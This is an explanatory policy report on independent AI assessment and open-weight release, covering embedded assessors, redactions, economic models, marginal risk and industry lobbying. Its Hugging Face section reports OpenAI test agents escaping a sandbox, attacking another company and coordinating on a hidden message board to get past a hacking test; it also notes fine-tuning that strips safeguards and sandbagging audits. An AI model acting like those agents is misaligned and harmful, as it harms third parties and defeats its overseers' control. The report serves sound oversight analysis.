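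Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the pilot does not provide "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors were well chosen, but argues that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also say the programme falls far short. Both sides say that the pilots are a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after their pilot, but haven't settled the details.

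OpenAI can ask for delays as well as redactions. It had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if a finding would help attackers. But the researchers who extracted books from commercial models chose to wait 90 days before publishing, and none of the companies could have extended that delay.

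The rule on staff remarks could matter more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The public would learn that information was missing, but probably not that a test was skipped.

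Apollo Research and Transluce both insisted on the right to describe the limits on their access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose own terms were secret.

Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), this committee is supposed to be able to block OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI will therefore have to answer to a body with the power to act, even about findings the public never sees. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, and outsiders can't check what it does with the findings.

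### Who pays the assessors

METR took no payment for its first assessment inside Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space. In 2025 OpenAI offered all its outside testers compensation, and some declined it.

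Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is more commercial. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under legal standards. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

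Private funding can make an assessor less dependent on fees from developers. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few organisations can raise that much, so refusing developers' payments may be practical mainly for the best-known assessors.

### What METR learned at Anthropic and could not publish

The first major result of METR's access to Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, which nobody could have reconstructed from a set of weights.

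METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

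Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

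Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use details of how the company had sped up its research. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Outside review is most useful when evidence is this ambiguous. For example, when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration on the index fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A statistician with another explanation could test it on the public scores, but not on the internal data.

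### The Hugging Face breach

Access by permission faced its hardest test after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. First reports had suggested that one or two were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common test of hacking ability.

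Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that they worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They looked at events between 26 June and 13 July, according to the version on Redwood Research's website.

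Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and describe its terms as narrow. The investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved in the breach. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

The investigators say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had a broad right to redact but seems to have used it sparingly, in contrast to Anthropic's redactions in November. Still, the statement covers only what the investigators saw and doesn't show what they would have concluded if they had been able to ask more than seven questions or run the model.

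Six days is also very little time. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would put in 144 hours in total. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game spent 160 hours on five models and judged only one correctly. The investigators at OpenAI had an easier task in one respect, because they knew something had gone wrong and could read what the agents had written, but they had to make sense of tens of thousands of messages.

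On 28 July, before this investigation appeared, METR set out what a thorough one would require. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and tools to search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. The team at OpenAI couldn't meet the first requirement because it didn't have access to the main model.

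OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators, METR and Redwood. METR and Redwood published the same investigation, so there was no second outside account to compare it with, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to two independent firms.

No law required OpenAI to give investigators access. Goyal and colleagues explain that the breach didn't count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 because the law defines such incidents narrowly. After a plane crash, by contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records from the airline and publish its conclusions without the airline's consent.

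Publishing the model's weights would have solved only part of this problem. Many teams could have run and repeated the missing experiment, putting copies of the model in a similar test to see whether they also formed a secret network. But weights contain no record of what the agents wrote to each other in July or when OpenAI's staff noticed. Publishing them would also have given everybody a model that had just helped break into another company, which is a strong reason not to do so.

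### What each route allows

Access by permission and access by publication suit different questions.

| What the public may want to know | Embedded assessor | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward bad behaviour? | Yes, if the company opens the records | Rarely, because few developers publish the data |
| Does the company monitor its unreleased models properly? | Yes, within the agreed scope | No |
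| Can users remove the safeguards by fine-tuning? | Only if the company allows the test | Yes |
| Does the model treat a certain group unfairly? | Only if the assessor chooses to look | Yes, and anyone can choose to look |
| Would another team reach the same result? | Only if the company admits one | Yes |

The assessors' agreed tasks concentrate on deception, sabotage, hacking and faster AI research. These could do enormous harm, but they are a small part of what people complain about. No assessor's stated tasks include checking whether a model rejects disabled tenants or has memorised a novelist's books. With open weights, a tenants' group or a novelist could investigate these questions without having to persuade anyone that they are important.

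One benefit of publication, according to Tse and colleagues, is that outsiders can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. An embedded assessor can do this too, and can compare the claims with internal records, but usually can't give the evidence to critics. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

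Published weights are also harder to withdraw than an assessor's access. The company can end that access at any time, and the government can cut it off, as it did with Fable 5.

### Partners or dependants

Outside review arranged by a developer and public scrutiny of released weights can support each other, as with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. While it could still decide not to publish, it asked outside experts to review this work over several weeks, because few organisations could have run such large experiments themselves. OpenAI changed some of its methods in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. After release, anyone with enough computing power could check the reviewers' work, including by trying a recommendation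 that OpenAI had rejected.

Transluce also writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", and it plans to continue its fully public research and to support wider access for other researchers. An insider who discovers a new kind of deception in a closed model can publish a test for it, which others can then run on open models. Assessors, in turn, often bring techniques developed on open models to their work on closed ones.

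Critics worry that a few chosen organisations will come to depend on the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

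The last point is the most serious. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Even supervisors with legal powers can become too deferential. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had secretly made there. In some of them, her colleagues seemed reluctant to press Goldman Sachs. METR has none of the Federal Reserve's powers, and it now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a report that angered one company might make the other more cautious about working with it.

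METR's conduct so far doesn't suggest that it fears Anthropic. It opened its November report by telling readers how much the company had removed, which was embarrassing for a firm about to go public. But pressure may affect an assessor in subtler ways, such as leading it to leave a question out of its next proposal or choose a milder adjective. Outsiders can't detect this if the evidence is private, whereas with public weights a rival can rerun the tests and point out what the assessor missed.

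Other assessors have different conflicts of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's main audience under the new agreement is OpenAI's research staff, so Mowshowitz compares its work to a contractor's. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI is accountable to outsiders. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably limit how quickly people can move between an assessor and OpenAI.

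Adding more assessors would reduce this dependence, but it would also increase the risk of leaks. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. A developer could still cite such incidents as a reason to admit only a few people, and that reason becomes stronger as assessors get more access.

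None of these agreements shows that private access can make up for a loss of public weights, because Anthropic and OpenAI already kept the weights of their best models private, and their assessors only added to what outsiders knew. A law that discouraged open release would affect companies such as Meta and Mistral, which would have no obligation to give METR access once they stopped releasing weights. To replace some of the lost scrutiny, the law would also have to make companies give access to assessors they neither chose nor paid, and give those assessors the right to publish their findings.

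## Who pays for restrictions and who pays for open release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has good reason to consider its own gains and losses, but less reason to consider the research outsiders would do with the weights or any harm that nobody could make it pay for. A rule that is expensive to follow can therefore stop a release that would have been beneficial overall, and a lax rule can allow one that is harmful overall.

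In this invented example, all figures are in millions of dollars. Publishing a model's weights would bring its developer 10. Complying with the law costs 2, and the developer expects to pay 5 in damages, which equals the expected harm to the public. The developer would gain 3 overall, so it publishes. If new rules raise the cost of compliance to 6, the developer would lose 1 by publishing, so it keeps the weights private. Outsiders' research on the model would have been worth 3, so the release would have brought total benefits of 13 at a total cost of 11.

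| | Cheap compliance | Costly compliance | Costly compliance, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from release | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of outsiders' research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compliance cost | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's expected liability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected public harm | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Developer's net result from release | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Everyone's net result from release | +6 | +2 | −13 |

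If the expected public harm is 20, withholding the weights is right. But if compliance cost 2 and liability stayed at 5, the developer would publish the dangerous model too, gaining 3 even though everyone together would lose 9. The example also assumes that extra compliance spending doesn't make the model safer. If it paid for tests that led the developer to fix serious faults, harm and liability would both fall, and the developer might publish after all.

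### What economic models predict

Several research groups have built mathematical models of how developers respond to such rules. In the model by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). Another firm then pays to adapt it, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ, and charges a penalty, *p*, for any model that falls short. A developer that would otherwise stay closed opens its model up to the threshold only if

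*p* ≥ θ × [(δ − ε − *c*)α₁ + α₀].

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputation it gains from an open one, and *c* is the hosting cost it saves by letting others run the model. The model's performance is α₀ before the other firm adapts it and α₁ afterwards. α₀ also appears on its own because a better model costs more to document and release.

If δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, *c* is 0.01 and both performance figures are 1, a threshold of 0.5 has no effect unless the penalty is at least about 0.7. If both performance figures are 5, the penalty must be at least about 3.5. Developers of the best models therefore have the strongest reason to stay closed and pay the penalty. When they do, the rule lowers profits for both the developer and the adapting firm without making the model more open. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws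 the model. With weak models, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off, because the adapting firm improves the model enough to raise their joint revenue.

In Qiu and colleagues' economic model, the penalty *p* falls on closed developers, much as the EU AI Act exempts some open models from duties that apply to closed ones. A release restriction penalizes open developers instead, which makes *p* negative, so a developer would need a stronger commercial reason to open its model. Qiu and colleagues also leave out safety risks, and the only outsider they include is a firm that shares the revenue, so their results can't show whether a given restriction justifies the burden it places on researchers.

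*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies safety rules in a setting where a developer first makes a model somewhat safe and a downstream firm can then make it safer. Customers pay more for safer models, but each additional unit of safety costs more to add than the last. In a simple example of the main result, each company earns 1 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount it adds.

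| Rule | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Firm must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, firm 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, when the law sets a safety standard only for the downstream firm, the developer can stop spending on safety because the firm has to meet the standard anyway. The product becomes less safe than with no rule, and the firm bears nearly all the cost. When the law sets a suitable standard for each company, both earn more and the product is safer, since each can rely on the other to do its share. This result counts against the common proposal to regulate uses of AI but not developers. But Laufer and colleagues did not study open release, and their downstream firm wants to sell a safe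 product, unlike a criminal who removes safeguards.

Forcing developers to be more open can also harm the firms that build on their models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer that expects a competitor to arrive. The developer may charge a low fee at first so that a customer gains experience with its model and has a reason to stay. If the law requires full openness, the customer can reuse published tools and settings with the competitor's model and will probably leave. The developer then has no reason to keep the early fee low, and the customer may invest less in adapting the model than it would without the law. This harm can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

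*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison of release policies. It counts harm from misuse, the value of giving defenders access, and benefits such as privacy and the ability to audit a model. With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and then publish the weights. Immediate publication with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent controlled access. Publication with almost no safeguards is the worst.

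Which policy ranks best depends heavily on the inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3% and controlled access in 18.3%. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the input ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. He chose the input values for illustration, so these percentages aren't the odds that a policy is right. But because the results vary so much, a confident answer in either direction requires measurements that Commey says nobody has made, such as how long serious attackers need to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds.

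### Estimates of compliance costs

Compliance costs are easier to measure than harm, but published estimates cover different things. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, called the cost negligible. The estimate was based on the European Parliament's draft, which differed from the final Act.

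A compliance cost can stop an open release even if it is a small share of the total investment. If the developer in the invented example had spent $500 million on its model, 1.34% would be $6.7 million, more than the compliance cost that stopped the release. But most of the EU's duties for advanced models apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so their cost shouldn't affect that choice. Only the extra cost of open release should, such as the cost of making safeguards withstand fine-tuning. The Future Society's percentages don't separate this extra cost from the rest.

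When the European Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000. The estimate was for applications such as recruitment software, and the proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models.

A proposed California measure would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees and penalties would generally cover this, so AI companies would pay much of it on top of their own compliance costs. The office said companies might change their investment decisions in response, but considered this uncertain.

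A post from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It proposes instead having ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need. This is quick, but there is little reason to expect chatbots to predict accurately what a company's lawyers will charge. It would be better to ask Mistral and other developers already covered by the AI Act how many hours they spent on each duty, and how many of those they would also have spent on a closed model.

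### What different groups could lose

Academics seldom pay for compliance, since few university models come near the thresholds. Their research suffers when a company withholds a model they would have studied, though few could have run the largest models anyway. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Volunteers have less money than companies and usually no lawyers. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They used software to find relevant discussions among more than 50,000 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, then read a sample closely. People there valued open models for privacy, for freedom to experiment, and because no company could suddenly change or withdraw them. They complained about the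 steep learning curve and found closed models better at some tasks, such as working in several languages.

Some members thought the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047 was incompatible with open release, which was true only of the bill's first version. A volunteer who can't afford legal advice might give up a project because of a duty that no longer exists, so unclear drafting can deter projects even when the law itself would not. The forum attracts enthusiasts, and Lee and colleagues didn't survey a representative sample, so the study is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

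The benefits of open weights seem to depend on money as well as access, since richer countries tend to use open-weight models in a larger share of their research. Researchers in poorer countries are often said to gain the most from open weights. Tse and colleagues list benefits for developing regions, such as being able to study and adapt advanced models and to use them without a reliable internet connection, but they don't measure any of these. A laboratory with one graphics card would probably lose far more from a general ban on hosting Chinese models than from a rule that covered only the largest models.

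Downstream firms have a more obvious financial stake. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. Meta has said that running Llama 3.1 405B on a company's own equipment costs about half as much per request as using GPT-4o. A firm that loses access to new open models might have to accept a closed provider's prices and its decisions about when to retire a model.

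Some people who never use a model's weights still depend on the independent evidence that open weights make possible. Novelists, for example, learned how much of their books Llama had memorised because its weights were available. But the same release may limit what a court can do for them, since copies of their books may stay in circulation for good if the weights can't be recalled.

Losing open weights would hurt speakers of minority languages mainly by making faults harder to correct. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives worse advice in Welsh than in English. A Welsh speaker can discover this without access to the weights by asking the same questions in both languages. But if the developer doesn't think the Welsh market is worth the effort, somebody else has to fix the model, and that usually requires fine-tuning.

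### Harm from open release

Open release also has victims. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, has documented offenders making new images of children who had already been abused. These children had no say in the release of the models, gained nothing from it, and will rarely be able to identify whoever made the images.

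Platforms can stop offering modified versions of open-weight models, which makes them harder to find, but nobody can recall the existing copies or see who is using them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. That count doesn't show how many of the models have caused harm. Some people on r/LocalLLaMA, for example, wanted models that would talk about subjects closed models wouldn't discuss.

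Open release can cause harm even without malicious users. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without the user noticing. A fault in a popular open model can also spread to the many products built on it. A company that runs its own model can mark the model's text or images as AI-generated, but people running an open model can leave the marks out.

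Most laws aimed at advanced models would have done nothing about abusive images, because image generators need far less computing power than the largest language models. Stability AI reported that the first public version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Even at full speed, that comes to

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations,

about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes, which have not yet happened, whereas the best-documented victims of open release were harmed with small models. Criminal law, the removal of abusive material from training data and pressure on hosting platforms are likely to do more for them than a rule about frontier models.

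### Marginal risk

Researchers try to estimate the marginal risk of releasing an open model, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, earlier open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The chance that somebody will misuse the model is not enough to decide whether releasing it was a mistake, because the same person might have done the same harm without it.

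In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models overall came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

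These results suggest that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But they are also alarming, because several models that can't be withdrawn scored close to expert level on a dangerous subject. The comparison with the closed model is less reassuring, because OpenAI can refuse requests to that model and watch for suspicious accounts, so an open model with the same score can pose a greater risk.

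Another weakness of comparing each release with earlier open models is that every release makes the next one look less dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk. If each of 20 releases raised the total by 2%, for example, together they would raise it by about 49%. A regulator could guard against this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with recent models.

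Marginal risk also differs by type of user. In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker such as a state agency takes an average of about 1.05 years to obtain an equivalent of a withheld model, by theft, purchase or its own work. Ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. A year after the developer decides to withhold the weights, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack an equivalent, so release would help a larger share of the defenders. It would help unskilled attackers most, because hardly any of them could get a substitute, and simple safeguards are also most likely to stop them. These waiting times are assumptions, but a regulator using this method must at least specify whom a restriction is meant to delay.

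In July 2026, AISI estimated from advertised prices that one long simulated attack on a network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap models make it affordable to attack many more targets, but they also let a small organisation test its own network more often. These estimates cover only use of the model, and an attack also takes skilled people and a vulnerable target.

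### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, companies began to argue publicly over who gains from restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 started the dispute because the model performed nearly as well as American frontier models. On 24 July, a coalition that Fortune (2026) describes as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

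The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition, arguing that open models spread the benefits of AI, increase competition, and let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also claim that openness helps safety because a broad community can examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

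*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* cites no studies. Open weights do allow the broad community of examiners that the letter describes, but it is much less certain that many people will examine the models, given how few outsiders examined X's published code. The first 25 signatories, listed in the letter's original version, also had a financial or institutional interest in the outcome.

| Main interest | First signatories |
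|---|---|
| Selling chips or servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies |
| Hosting or distributing models | Microsoft, Hugging Face, Telnyx |
| Developing open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Using models in their products or operations | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow |
| Investing in start-ups or lobbying for them | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
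| Ranking models | Arena |
| Supporting open-source software | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

Some companies that signed the open-weights letter have interests in both open and closed models. Meta was already selling access to Muse Spark, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and owns a large stake in the company, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* states that no signatory sells access to a closed frontier model.

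On the day the letter backing open AI was published, Constantin (2026) argued in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the leading closed-model companies would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, and by August Amazon and SpaceX had also signed. This weakens the idea that closed developers all want restrictions, although signing required little of them. The letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model, and OpenAI and Google both release some open weights alongside their closed flagships.

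Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because those businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

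Amodei also proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against companies that copy American models by distillation on an industrial scale, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. All three measures would benefit Anthropic commercially, because the first two would slow its Chinese competitors and the tests would probably be harder for open models to pass. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money too.

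The signatories expect wide access to dangerous capabilities to benefit defenders, because defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to benefit, especially in biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Nvidia answers, in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" and that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves.

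Both could be right about different subjects. Wider access may well help defenders in software, because a company can repair a flaw and send the correction to its users within days. Nobody can do this for the human immune system, so a rule that treated hacking and biology separately would fit the evidence better than a single rule for all powerful open models.

The two sides also differ on when the government should act. The signatories support testing but want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a developer can withdraw the product afterwards, but a developer can't withdraw open weights, so for the most dangerous capabilities the government would be acting too late to prevent the harm.

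### Moving the costs

Size thresholds are the simplest way to spare small developers. Universities, volunteers and most start-ups pay nothing under California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. But size is only a rough guide to danger. A threshold low enough to cover the image generators used for abuse would also cover much harmless research.

A safe harbour for developers would reduce the fear of lawsuits. Unlike the protection for outside testers, it would limit a developer's liability for what others do with its weights if the developer had first passed specified tests. In the invented example with costly compliance, cutting expected liability from 5 to 2 would turn the developer's loss of 1 into a gain of 2, so it would publish. But the expected harm would still be 5, and the victims would bear the other 3 unless another source, such as a public fund or compulsory insurance,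 compensated them.

The government could instead pay for some of the testing. If it covered 2 of the 6 that compliance costs, the developer would gain 1 by publishing. Taxpayers would spend 2, and the release would leave everyone together 2 better off after subtracting that spending. Publicly funded tests could also produce results that anyone can read, whereas a company may keep its own results private. Subsidies to firms that use AI models call for caution, because Xu and colleagues find that in some cases they lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open.

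Some safety measures may be cheap enough that developers need no help. Casper and colleagues cite a method that filtered dangerous biology out of training data and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A user can't restore such knowledge by removing the model's refusals, because the model never learned it. But an attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to do little against simpler behaviour such as insults.

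Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, spreads the cost over time. For a release that starts with selected defenders, Commey calculates how likely they are to install protection before either the public release or the moment when a sophisticated attacker obtains an equivalent model:

probability = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders install protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's baseline uses yearly rates of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, so defenders need almost five months on average to install protection. At those rates, an eleven-day delay, as with Kimi K3, would succeed about 7% of the time. A delay of three weeks, roughly what Mistral allowed for Large 4, would succeed 13% of the time, and a delay of three months 42%. Even an unlimited delay would succeed only 72% of the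 time, because some attackers would find a substitute before defenders installed protection.

A short delay can still be useful for finding faults in the model itself, since the developer can correct them before publication makes them permanent. A three-month delay limits outside scrutiny far less than permanent secrecy does. It most affects people who want to check a model while it is new, such as journalists, who are unlikely to be among the selected testers. A developer could partly make up for this by including independent researchers in the early access and letting them publish on the day the weights come out.
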